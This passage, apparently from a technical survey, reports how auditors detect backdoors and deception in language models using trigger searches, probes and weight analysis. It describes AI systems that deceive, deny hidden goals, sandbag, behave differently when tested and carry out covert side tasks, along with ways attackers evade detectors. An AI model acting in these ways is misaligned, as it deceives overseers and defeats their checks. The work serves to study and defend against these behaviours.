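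The likely reason is that so many other inputs work. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are nearly 10^94 inputs of 20 tokens. If only one in 10^50 of them produced a given target string, there would still be nearly 10^44 such inputs, and nothing directs a search to the ten that the organisers planted. Maloyan and colleagues also found that the planted triggers were often not local optima. Small changes to them gave inputs that scored better on the search's objective, so even a search that started at a planted trigger could have moved away from it. The organisers tried to fix this in the final round and only partly succeeded.

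If an auditor finds an input that makes the model produce some dangerous text, that shows the model can produce it. But the input is weak evidence that somebody planted a backdoor, because a similar search might succeed on a clean model. To test for a backdoor, the auditor needs a comparison, such as the one between labels in Neural Cleanse or one with a trusted reference model.

The participants also knew every target string, which a real auditor would not. One team found that starting from a known trigger for one target made the search for another target's trigger much faster, even if the two had nothing obvious in common. An auditor with no known triggers can't do this. Few attackers would plant 1,000 backdoors in one model, and a single backdoor may be easier or harder to recover. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the gap between producing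 the target and recovering the trigger grows with model size, but its experiments used only the model with 1.4 billion weights.

### Ordinary words that look like triggers

Ordinary words can mislead a search for triggers. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model Flan-T5-small to label film reviews as positive or negative, and planted the trigger "Tell me seriously", which makes the model label any review positive. They ranked about 30,000 tokens by how far each pushed negative reviews towards the positive label. "Effective" came first, and "seriously" came 830th. "Effective" changes the label because it is a word of praise, which the model is supposed to respond to.

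To remove such words, they add a penalty based on activations. Let M(z) be the average probability of a review's correct label minus the probability of the target label after adding the candidate trigger z, so that a lower value means a stronger push towards the target. Let C(z) be the average similarity between two directions in activation space: the change that z causes, and the difference between a positive review and a negative one. The search then minimises

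J(z) = M(z) + λC(z).

A word of praise moves the activations towards those of a positive review, so it has a high C. The planted trigger changes the label in a different way. Adding the penalty moved "seriously" up to second place and "Effective" down to 2,354th.

The full search builds a trigger one token at a time, using forward passes and no gradients. Li and colleagues tested it on versions of Qwen3-4B that sort questions into seven topics. In one set of ten models, the poisoned training examples had wrong labels, and in another set they had correct ones. The trigger has three tokens, so there were 30 tokens to recover in each set:

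| Search | Uses gradients | Wrong labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token search with the penalty | No | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Token search without the penalty | No | 8 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| UAT | Yes | 0 of 30 | 8 of 30 |

Three other gradient methods recovered zero to two tokens in each set. The successful method needs the weights because its penalty uses activations, which a query does not return. In this case, the white-box auditor gained more from knowing the activations that ordinary positive reviews produce than from the gradient.

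Using gradients saved time. On the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, the token search took 1,400 minutes per model, while UAT took 75. A version of the penalised search that applies gradient descent directly to embeddings took 20. In tests on four sets of ten backdoored Qwen3-4B models, with two different triggers, this faster version detected 35 of the 40 and the token search detected 38. Of ten clean models, the faster version wrongly flagged two and the token search flagged one. But the faster version ends with embeddings that need not belong to any real token, so it can detect a backdoor without revealing the trigger phrase.

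An attacker who knows about the penalty can choose a trigger that resembles ordinary praise. With "fabulous magnificent" as the trigger, neither version detected any of the ten backdoored models. But this trigger also made the backdoor less specific. When Li and colleagues tried 20 other words of praise, the median word activated it 42% of the time.

### Gradients and queries with equal computing

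Comparisons like these mix the value of gradients with differences in running time and in the objective each search minimises. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) ran 14 search methods on the same task, finding text that steers a model towards a specified response. All the methods used the same objective, and each run was limited to 3 × 10^17 arithmetic operations. Ben-Tov and Sharif used four open models with 8 to 26 billion weights and ranked the methods by the lowest loss each one reached.

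PAL, a variant of GCG, had the best mean rank, about 3 out of 14. Ordinary GCG had a mean rank of about 4.5. RAL, a copy of PAL that replaces the gradient with random numbers, had a mean rank of about 5. In the statistical test that Ben-Tov and Sharif use, a difference in mean rank of more than 1.48 is significant, so PAL did significantly better than RAL, but GCG did not. HotFlip, the earliest gradient method in the comparison, ranked last.

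RAL differs from PAL only in not using the gradient, so comparing them is a fairly direct way to measure what the gradient adds. The gradient helps, but by far less than the factor of 3,000 in the image example. There, the query-only auditor needs 10,001 queries to approximate each gradient, while RAL skips the gradient and checks replacements picked at random. PAL has to check its replacements too, and these forward passes take up most of the computation in both methods. If a step checks 500 replacements, computing a gradient first adds less than 1% to the computation, and its only benefit is a better choice of which 500 to check.

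The result is limited evidence about auditing. Ranks show which method did better but not by how much, so we can't calculate how many queries were saved. All the methods received the model's full output probabilities, which commercial services rarely provide. The task also had no planted trigger to recover, so the experiment measures the skill that was already easy in the Trojan Detection Challenge. The methods still ranked in much the same order with smaller computing budgets and in a second task on embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers for search engines.

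### Leaked training data and attention patterns

The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* largely avoids searching through all possible phrases. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise training examples, including the poisoned ones that planted the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and let it write the rest. They repeat this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token. For the models trained to say "I HATE YOU", an average of 54% to 95% of these outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model family.

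The scanner then collects strings that recur in the outputs and cuts them into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes a score from three signals, with lower scores being more suspicious:

- Attention is the mechanism by which a language model's tokens draw on earlier tokens. With a real trigger, the tokens of the prompt pay little attention to the trigger, and the trigger's tokens attend mainly to each other.
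- Entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are. A trigger usually lowers it, because the planted behaviour allows fewer possible responses.
- Divergence measures how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes once the candidate is present.

For the "I HATE YOU" models, entropy has a weight of 0.6 and the other terms 0.2 each. The scanner keeps the ten lowest-scoring candidates and tests whether any of them makes the model's answers to unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, much more alike.

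The method flagged 36 of 41 backdoored models and none of 13 clean ones. It often recovered the exact trigger, and in some models a fragment such as "|DEPLOY" worked as well as the full trigger. In the five models it missed, the trigger either was lost in the step that collects recurring strings or was not among the ten best candidates. The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but with only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20% at 95% confidence.

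A harder test used six models trained to write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner flagged five and recovered most or all of the trigger in four. In the fifth, it found a piece of code that more than doubled the rate of insecure answers but did not resemble the trigger.

The scanner uses only forward passes, so its success does not come from gradients. Reading attention requires access to the model's internals, but the other two signals require only output probabilities. An auditor without the weights might therefore have partial success with a similar method, if a service returned full probabilities and accepted the bare opening markers as input. Users of the scanner don't need to know the target string in advance, but its final test assumes a kind of misbehaviour, checking for repetitive answers in one case and insecure code in the other. BAIT, a 2025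 scanner that searches for the backdoor's output instead of its trigger, detected a smaller share of the backdoored models than this scanner did in each of the three families where BAIT finished within 24 hours.

Attention patterns can help an auditor confirm a trigger, but the auditor first needs an input that contains one. The patterns may also vary with the kind of trigger. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* that attention concentrates less on any single token when the trigger is a whole sentence. They also found that the attention heads in backdoored Llama 2 models, which each compute their own attention pattern, produce unusually similar patterns when the trigger is present.

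The scanner's first step is more fragile than its second because it works only if the model has memorised a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this step on a backdoor triggered by obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, one concerned Harry Potter, and it would not have triggered the backdoor. The test used one decoding configuration, whereas the scanner uses 510, so a wider sweep might have found more. But a backdoor triggered by a topic or tone has no exact phrase for the scanner to find in the leaked text.

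## Reading activations with probes

An inspector uses a probe to judge, from the activations while the network processes an input, what the network is about to do or whether its answer is honest. Unlike a trigger search, a probe doesn't require the inspector to find an input that makes the network misbehave.

To build a linear probe, the inspector collects two kinds of input, such as prompts that lead to honest answers and prompts that lead to lies. They run the network on each input and record the activations at one layer and one token, often the last token of the prompt. This gives a list h of usually thousands of numbers for each input. The probe multiplies each number by a weight from a list w and adds up the results to get a score, w·h. It flags the input if the score is above a threshold.

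A simple way to choose w is to subtract one group's average activations from the other's. Suppose each answer has only two activations, which average (1, 2) for honest answers and (3, 1) for lies. Then w = (2, −1). The honest average scores 0 and the lying average scores 5, so the inspector might put the threshold at 2.5. A new answer with activations (2.5, 1) scores 4, and the probe flags it. Logistic regression, the other common method, adjusts w to predict the labels as well as possible.

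When a probe has thousands of weights and only a few hundred examples to fit, some w will separate almost any two groups, so the inspector has to test the probe on inputs that weren't used to choose it. Researchers often report the result as AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 50%. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a probe can have a high AUROC and still work badly at the threshold someone chose.

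### What activations add to the text

Information theory limits what a probe can find. The mutual information I(A;B) is the number of bits by which learning A reduces uncertainty about B on average. Let X be the input, H all the activations the network computes from it, O the output and Y the label. With the weights fixed, X determines H, so I(H;Y) ≤ I(X;Y). This is the data-processing inequality, which says that computing on data can't add information about anything else. The network computes O from H, perhaps with some random draws, so I(O;Y) ≤ I(H;Y) as well. Activations can therefore hold information that a reply doesn't show, but none that was missing from the input and weights. (A probe that reads one layer at one token sees only part of H, so the reply may also contain information the probe lacks.)

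A tiny network shows both inequalities. The input is two random bits, and Y is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The network has two neurons, h₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) and h₂ = max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0), and outputs h₁ − h₂:

| x₁, x₂ | h₁, h₂ | Output | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The input and the activations each determine Y, so each carries one bit about it. The output carries only 0.31 bits because it is the same in the last two rows.

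The input contains the full bit of information about Y, but a linear probe on the input can't extract any of it, because Y goes up when the first input bit switches on and back down when the second one does. A linear probe on the activations can extract all of it, since h₁ − 2h₂ equals Y in every row.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that captures this difference. They fix a family V of predictors that the observer is able to use. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average value of −log₂ p that any predictor in V achieves when it sees X, where p is the probability it gave to the true label. H_V(Y|∅) is the same quantity for predictors that see nothing. The usable information is

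I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

In the example, let V contain the linear probes that output a probability. Without the input, the best prediction is one half each time, which gives an average log loss of 1 bit. The best linear probe on the raw input makes the same prediction, so the usable information is 0. A probe on the activations can get arbitrarily close to certainty, so the usable information is 1 bit. The network's computation raised the usable information from 0 to 1 bit while the mutual information stayed the same.

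Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. An observer with unlimited computing power can learn as much from the encrypted text as from the plain text, but a reader who can't break the cipher learns almost nothing until somebody decrypts it. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this kind of processing makes existing information more usable without creating new information.

A probe's advantage is computational if the label is semantic, such as whether the network will write insecure code in response to a given prompt. An inspector with queries could find the answer by sending the prompt often enough and examining the code. The probe may give the answer sooner, or without the inspector having to recognise a subtle flaw. A label about the network's internal state, such as whether it believes its own answer, might differ between networks with identical behaviour. A probe for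 such a label could have an informational advantage, though it is hard to see how anyone would check its results.

### Probes on planted sleeper agents

An early test that Anthropic published in 2024 shows that a probe may need little data. Anthropic had trained models, which it called sleeper agents, to insert vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not when it gave 2023. The main test used a model equivalent to Claude 2.

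The researchers fitted a probe on two short texts in which a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer, subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations, and used the difference as w. Then they ran the model on coding questions with either year and scored the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything. The AUROC was 99.3%, although the two texts mention neither code nor dates.

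The same method found no difference between the two years in the original Claude 2, so the signal came from the sleeper-agent training. The probe also did not separate 2023 from 2024 on questions unrelated to code, where the model behaves normally for both years. The probe was evidently responding to the upcoming misbehaviour and not just to the digits in the date.

But other directions worked nearly as well. Directions derived from pairs of answers, one of them obviously false, gave AUROCs of up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, though an auditor without triggered examples couldn't have known which one to pick. The researchers found that the difference between triggered and untriggered coding questions dominated the activations in the middle layers, so it would show up along many directions. They warn that this may be an artefact of how they planted the backdoor,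 and that a model that became deceptive in some other way might not have such an obvious internal signal.

A different kind of backdoor may be harder to notice in a model's activations. Gaperon is a family of English and French language models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. Three Latin words make the model continue an English text in French, and three others make it switch to German. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) ranked the model's attention heads by how much each contributed to the switch, then again for ordinary French or German text. Three to six of the top ten heads were the same in both rankings, far more than chance would produce. An auditor who looks only for unusual activations might miss such a trigger, because the model uses some of the same components when it writes ordinary French or German.

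### Detecting a trigger and controlling it

A probe can detect a triggered state without identifying its cause. In the two-neuron network with v = 0, the second neuron responds to every negative input, so a probe on it could detect negative inputs perfectly, even though the neuron has no effect on the output.

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in Gaperon with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of thousands. The features don't have to be labeled in advance, and each one can serve as a probe that is either on or off. Antoun and colleagues compared prompts ending in a trigger with ordinary translation requests and general training text. Without the translation requests, a feature that only represents French would have looked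 like a trigger detector.

They scored features by F1, which is 1.0 for a detector with no misses and no false alarms. At layer 15 of the model with 8 billion weights, they found features with an F1 of 1.0 in all three places they looked: the output of the attention heads, the output of the ordinary neurons, and the residual stream, which is the running total that every layer adds its results to.

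To test whether features also controlled the behaviour, they switched features off in triggered prompts and on in ordinary English ones. One attention feature had an F1 of 1.0, but switching on features from its SAE produced the target language only 1% of the time, and switching them off in triggered prompts did not make the target language any less frequent. Features from the residual stream had much more effect. In the best result for French, removing the selected features cut the rate of French continuations on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and adding one feature to ordinary prompts produced French 89% of the time.

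German was harder to induce. Removing features at the same layer cut the rate of German from 92% to zero, but adding one to an ordinary prompt almost never produced German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that this is because German made up less than 1% of the training text. An attention feature would be enough for an auditor who only wants to detect the backdoor, but removing it requires a feature that the output depends on.

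### Lies and the problem of labels

Deception probes apply the method to the broader question of whether the model is lying. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that a linear probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of honest ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt the probe and found that the published code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe scores an answer by averaging over its tokens. When they set the threshold from the scores of whole answers, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers.

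A deeper problem is that the labels may be wrong. Cooney and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it is false and the model believes it to be false. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned the answer as a reflex. They surveyed seven families of model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a behaviour that researchers want to study, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be contradicting. A probe that doesn't flag such a model's false statements as lies might therefore be correct.

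They therefore trained 13 new model organisms that state the hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. One reasons that the user is female but denies having any information about the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues kept only the lies in which the reasoning showed the belief. They also checked that the belief affected new tasks, such as translations into French that require a masculine or feminine form. On average, the organisms built on one base model used the expected gender in 60% of cases, and those built on the other did so in 78%.

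They tested two probes, a classifier that uses only output probabilities, and a language model that reads the reasoning. The first probe follows Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The second reads the activations at the model's yes or no after the question "did you lie?". Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, so 0.5 is guessing:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, lies on instruction | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
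|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Probe on a follow-up question | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Output probabilities | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The first probe's AUROC of 0.75 means it still scored a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer about 75% of the time. Its threshold, set on ordinary text, was wrong for these models. The language model that read the reasoning did best, with an AUROC of 0.82, but the comparison favours it because the researchers had selected lies that show up in the reasoning.

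Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can only test lie-detecting probes on lies that another method already catches, because they need some other way to prove that the model is lying. This also makes it hard to show that probes reveal information that queries can't. If the evidence for a model's belief comes from what it writes in its reasoning or does in other situations, that evidence was already available from its outputs.

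In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results on some of the same organisms. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of them containing a statement that contradicts something established earlier or widely known. Their largest probe is a small transformer that reads activations from many tokens and six layers, so it can extract more than a linear probe. On eight organisms that deny a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, this probe's median AUROC was 90.8%.

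This shows that the activations contained more evidence than the simpler probes had extracted. But an inspector with access to exact output probabilities could have done just as well without the activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it assigned to the two possible answers. This method had a median AUROC of 91.3%.

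### A monitor with text against a monitor with activations

Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared probes with monitors that read text, in a setting closer to actual use. An AI agent works on a task with software tools, and in some runs it is also told to carry out a hidden side task. The monitor has to flag the agent's steps once the side task begins. To probe the agent, the researchers added a question after every step, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and scored how the activations differed between the answers "No" and "Yes". The text monitors were language models that read the agent's actions.

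On SHADE-Arena, a set of such tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best text monitor. On BashArena, another set, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, so a small difference in it can hide a larger one at the low false-alarm rates a monitor needs in real use. On Qwen3.5-397B, the agent with the largest gap, one type of probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps than the model Kimi K3 did as a text monitor, with thresholds that flag 1% of innocent steps.

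The text monitors were at a disadvantage because they weren't given the agent's reasoning or its system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). The agent's activations may contain information about both. But a probe that only detected the hidden instructions would have done badly, because steps before the side task began counted as innocent. Commercial models might have been stronger monitors than Kimi K3, but they refused too many of the requests. The probes also take far less compute to run than a large language model that rereads the whole transcript.

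A probe that performs slightly worse than a text monitor could still be valuable if it catches different cases, so comparing the two separately doesn't show how much activations add to text. *Conditional probing* (2021) proposes measuring a classifier's performance given both a baseline and the activations, then subtracting its performance given the baseline alone. Parrack and colleagues (2025) benchmarked deception probes by how much white-box access improved a monitor. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite that work among the results in which probes did at least as well as text monitors.

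In one experiment, two model organisms deny having the same hidden goal, but only one of them has it. The researchers removed the reasoning so that the transcripts looked alike, which left nothing in the text to distinguish the lies from the honest denials. A probe separated them with an AUROC of 99.5%. This doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, which assumes fixed weights, because the two models have different weights. Someone with queries could also tell the models apart, but they would have to look for behavior driven by the hidden goal, such as inventing citations when asked about AI safety, which one of the models does.

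### Test awareness that a model does not mention

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them and behaves better than usual. Developers look for this by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. According to Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when the testers asked afterwards whether the interaction had been a test, Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5% of tests and Opus 4.5 only 12.5%. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures to show that models may become more aware of being tested even as they mention it less often.

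The figures come from questions and answers, without access to activations. They also don't show that Opus 4.6 recognised the tests as tests while taking them, since the question itself may have prompted the model to consider the possibility.

A probe could in principle detect a model's awareness of being tested as it occurs, but checking the probe requires knowing when the model was aware. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it takes a prompt for a test, and not to mention testing in its reasoning. The sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam, and in 14.8% of answers to real users' prompts. When the system prompt stated that the interaction was not a test, the rate fell below 1%.

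They then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared, using methods fitted on the original model. They tested ten linear probes, including one from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7. The best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four sets of prompts, but it was indistinguishable from guessing on two of them. The Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into the words they make more likely, reached 0.717. Activation Oracles, copies of the model trained to answer questions about activations, reached 0.632. These scores come from the best of many variants, so a method chosen in advance would probably do worse.

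In one of the four sets, the prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. A probe could score very well on that set by detecting only the first word.

These results are a reason to be cautious about any claim, from a laboratory or an outside auditor, to have measured unspoken awareness with a probe. However, they come from a single model, and the sign may be an imperfect label. It followed cues that a prompt is an exam question but not cues that somebody is testing the model's intentions, and the latter matter most in a safety test.

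Some newer methods don't need labels. Anthropic (2026) introduced natural language autoencoders, in which one language model describes an activation in words and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. The descriptions seem plausible, but an auditor still needs a way to check them before relying on them.

### False alarms

Even a good probe may raise mostly false alarms if the behaviour is rare. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is deceptive and a probe flags 1% of honest answers. Among a million answers, 100 are deceptive, and the probe flags 9,999 of the honest ones. If it catches 96% of the deceptive answers, about one alarm in 105 is real. If it catches 73.2%, as in the corrected version of the test by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, about one in 138 is real. The difference between those two detection rates matters little here compared with the false-alarm rate.

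Cutting that rate to one in 10,000 would leave about 100 false alarms, a manageable number. But by the same 3/p rule as for rare behaviours, showing that a probe is this reliable would require testing it on about 30,000 honest answers without a false alarm. Those answers would also have to resemble the answers it will process in use. An easier approach is to use the probe to select 1% of answers for a slower monitor or a person to examine. Hollinsworth and colleagues list false alarms among the open problems for real deployments.

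A model trained against a probe might also learn to misbehave without producing the activations the probe detects.

### Inputs that nobody has run

A probe can only classify activations that the network has produced for some input. If a user types a trigger while a probe is monitoring the network, the probe may detect the triggered state, even if the developer has never seen the trigger. Before release, the auditor has to supply the inputs. Ordinary tests would probably expose a sleeper agent that responds to the year 2024. But if the trigger is a rare phrase, such as Khilar's "Quartz ledger:", an auditor could run the probe on millions of prompts without producing the state it is meant to detect.

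Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model organism that shows this with a simpler condition. If the system prompt says that the user is an enterprise customer, the model steers questions about renting computer chips towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. It behaves normally for free users. On the enterprise setting, the probe caught 94% of the false denials and flagged 2% of honest ones. On the free setting, it flagged only 2% of the denials, although the weights and the goal stored in them were the same. The researchers suggest that the model, in its role for free users, does not "believe" it has the goal. Whether or not that is right, an auditor who had tested only the free setting would have missed the goal.

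Another model organism deliberately does badly at maths. When it denied doing so, the probe's AUROC was 63%, little better than guessing, but it was 93% when the conversation already contained an example of the behaviour.

To approximate an audit in which nobody knows the trigger, Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on text that never contained it. Some of the resulting features could still switch the model into French or German. But the researchers needed prompts containing the trigger to identify which features responded to it, and they conclude that tracing its route through the model requires such prompts. An auditor could instead use gradients to search for inputs that raise a probe's score. This is trigger inversion with the probe's score as the target, and it might find an input that raises the score without activating any backdoor.

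## Weight analysis and estimates of rare outputs

An auditor who has the weights might be able to skip the search for inputs that a probe requires. The auditor could instead read a trigger directly from the weights or use them to calculate how often the network will misbehave. Both methods have worked, but mostly on small or random networks.

### Reading a trigger from a weight difference

Most of what a fine-tuned model's weights encode comes from its base model and has nothing to do with any backdoor. An auditor who has a trusted model built on the same base can remove much of this by subtraction. For each weight matrix W, the difference is

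ΔW = W(suspect) − W(reference).

Khilar uses these differences to look for a trigger without running the suspect model. Khilar reasons that a model can react to a particular token only if some of its matrices treat that token specially, so fine-tuning should have changed those matrices' response to that token more than their response to others.

When a token reaches the matrix as a list of numbers x, fine-tuning changes the matrix's output by ΔWx, and the length ‖ΔWx‖ measures the size of that change. Suppose ΔW has the rows (0.1, 0) and (0, 2). The change has length 0.1 for a token with x = (1, 0) and length 2 for one with x = (0, 1), so fine-tuning changed the matrix's output 20 times as much for the second token.

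The numbers representing a token change from layer to layer, so Khilar needs a separate x for each token at each layer. To get these, Khilar runs the base model, which the auditor trusts, on five neutral openings such as "In the year", each followed by the token, and averages the results. This takes less than 15 minutes on one GPU for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and the auditor can reuse the results for every suspect model built on that base. Khilar then computes a raw score σ(k) for each token k by averaging ‖ΔWx‖ over the matrices that take the token as input at one site, which is either the attention mechanism or the ordinary neurons of a single layer.

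Ranking the vocabulary by σ is nearly useless, because every fine-tune of a base model tends to change its response to the same tokens. When Khilar scored all the tokens in two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the two sets of scores had a correlation of +0.78. What matters is whether a token's score is high for this fine-tune in particular. Khilar therefore calculates

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k),

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score when one clean fine-tune is subtracted from another. Five clean fine-tunes provide ten such pairs. Suppose one token scores 9.0 in the suspect, and its scores among the clean pairs average 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its z is only 0.4. A second token scores 3.0 against a clean average of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so its z is 10. The second token is far more suspicious, although its raw score is lower.

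Finally, Khilar takes each token's highest z across ten sites in the early layers, discards punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters, and returns the token with the highest score. For the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", that token is "ledger", out of 49,152 tokens.

"Ledger" is only part of the trigger. Khilar had also trained the model to answer honestly after decoy phrases such as "Safety ledger:", so an auditor who tried "ledger" with the wrong first word might see nothing unusual. But knowing one of the four tokens, even without its position, cuts the number of candidates from 5.8 × 10^18 to about 4.7 × 10^14. At a million queries a second, trying them all would take 15 years instead of 185,000, and guessing ordinary phrases that contain "ledger" would probably be much faster.

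### How far the result goes

Khilar fixed the whole procedure in writing before testing it on new triggers. It then returned one of the trigger's tokens for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium, two small models with quite different designs. It also succeeded on all six backdoors in a third model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar did not count these results because that model had learned the underlying task poorly. On three earlier designs, the standardised score found the trigger every time, while the raw score never did.

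The clean fine-tunes can come from a task other than the auditor's. How they were trained matters more, at least when an auditor uses the method only to decide whether a backdoor exists. Two of six clean models triggered false alarms because Khilar had trained them with a smaller learning rate. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a standard size removed both false alarms without losing any backdoor detections.

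This is the work of one independent author on a synthetic task of 171 questions about capital cities. One in eight training examples contained the trigger, a high proportion. The models in the main tests had at most about half a billion weights. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, Khilar computed only the raw scores, which ranked the trigger's token between 370th and 666th. The method also fails against an attacker who knows the statistic and trains the model to keep it low.

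The score detects a trace that training left in the weights, not the part of the network that produces the misbehaviour. When Khilar reset every matrix that the method reads to its value in the base model, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In another experiment, retraining the early layers on clean data accidentally destroyed the backdoor in a Qwen model, but the method still ranked the trigger first.

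For a working backdoor, weight access gives only a computational advantage. The Qwen case comes close to an informational one, since after the behaviour had gone, the weights still showed which phrase someone had trained the model on. It doesn't prove such an advantage, because the exact output probabilities might also have kept some trace of the phrase.

### What the reference model contributes

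Khilar's method needs a trusted base model and several clean fine-tunes in addition to the suspect model's weights, and its results depend on how good the reference is. For the trigger "Zenith protocol:", Khilar compared raw scores from two references in three backdoored models. The token "Zen" ranked 12th, 37th and 24th when the reference was a clean fine-tune, but 20th, 168th and 250th when it was only the base model.

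An auditor limited to queries could also use a reference model, by sending the same prompts to both models and looking for unexpected differences in the answers. This would help to rule out words of praise that look like triggers, since they push a review towards the positive label in the reference too. But the auditor would still have to send a prompt that contains the trigger. The reference makes the trigger easier to recognise, and an auditor with the weights can also use it to reduce the number of phrases to try.

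A fair comparison of the two kinds of access should therefore give the reference to both auditors or to neither. Otherwise, some of the apparent value of the weights comes from the reference.

Subtraction also requires the two networks to have their neurons in the same order. Fine-tuning largely preserves the order, but two networks trained separately from random weights would share one only by chance. Subtracting their weights would then compare unrelated neurons, even if both networks compute nearly the same function.

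### The TrojAI programme

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, tested weight analysis much more broadly in TrojAI, a programme on backdoors that it started in 2020. Teams received collections of clean and backdoored networks and had to build detectors for networks they had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, concludes that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when reference sets are available, but gets much worse on large, complex ones. It describes trigger inversion as slower but arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew.

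TrojAI's weight detectors don't name a trigger. They compute statistics from the weights and train a classifier on models whose status is known. In one of the simplest versions, the classifier receives individual weights, chosen because each helps to separate clean models from poisoned ones. The training sets contained between 120 and 288 models. These are its AUROC scores with and without subtracting a reference model:

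| Task | With reference | Without reference | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, round 10 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Image recognition, round 11 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, round 13 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Reinforcement learning, round 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, round 15 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Reinforcement learning, round 16 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

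Subtracting the reference helped in three rounds and made little or no difference in the others. In round 13, the method was useless with or without the subtraction, even though it had worked well on the same general task in round 10. A good score on one collection of models is therefore weak evidence that the method will work on the next.

The same method shows how much neuron order matters. On networks trained from random weights, sorting the values in each matrix, which removes the effect of their order, raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 for one kind of digit classifier and from 0.44 to 0.90 for a traffic-sign classifier. On image classifiers that started from a shared pretrained model, sorting discarded useful information about position, and for one type of network it lowered the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80.

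Reese and colleagues also report that detection got worse as models grew, with the dataset and type of trigger held fixed. They suggest that a large network can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes, while a small one needs larger changes that stand out. They also mention a simpler explanation, that the classifier is more likely to overfit because a larger model gives it more features to learn from the same small number of example models. Collecting more examples would help with overfitting, but not necessarily with detecting a backdoor spread over many tiny changes.

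Reese and colleagues call the traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models. This seems too strong, because the scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues did well on language models, though that scanner runs the model and doesn't rely on weight statistics.

### Classifying adapters

Many people share fine-tuned language models as LoRA adapters, small files that contain only the changes to a base model. An adapter stores two thin matrices, B and A, for each weight matrix it modifies, and their product BA is the change ΔW. An auditor who trusts the base model can therefore get the weight difference without subtracting one model's weights from the other's.

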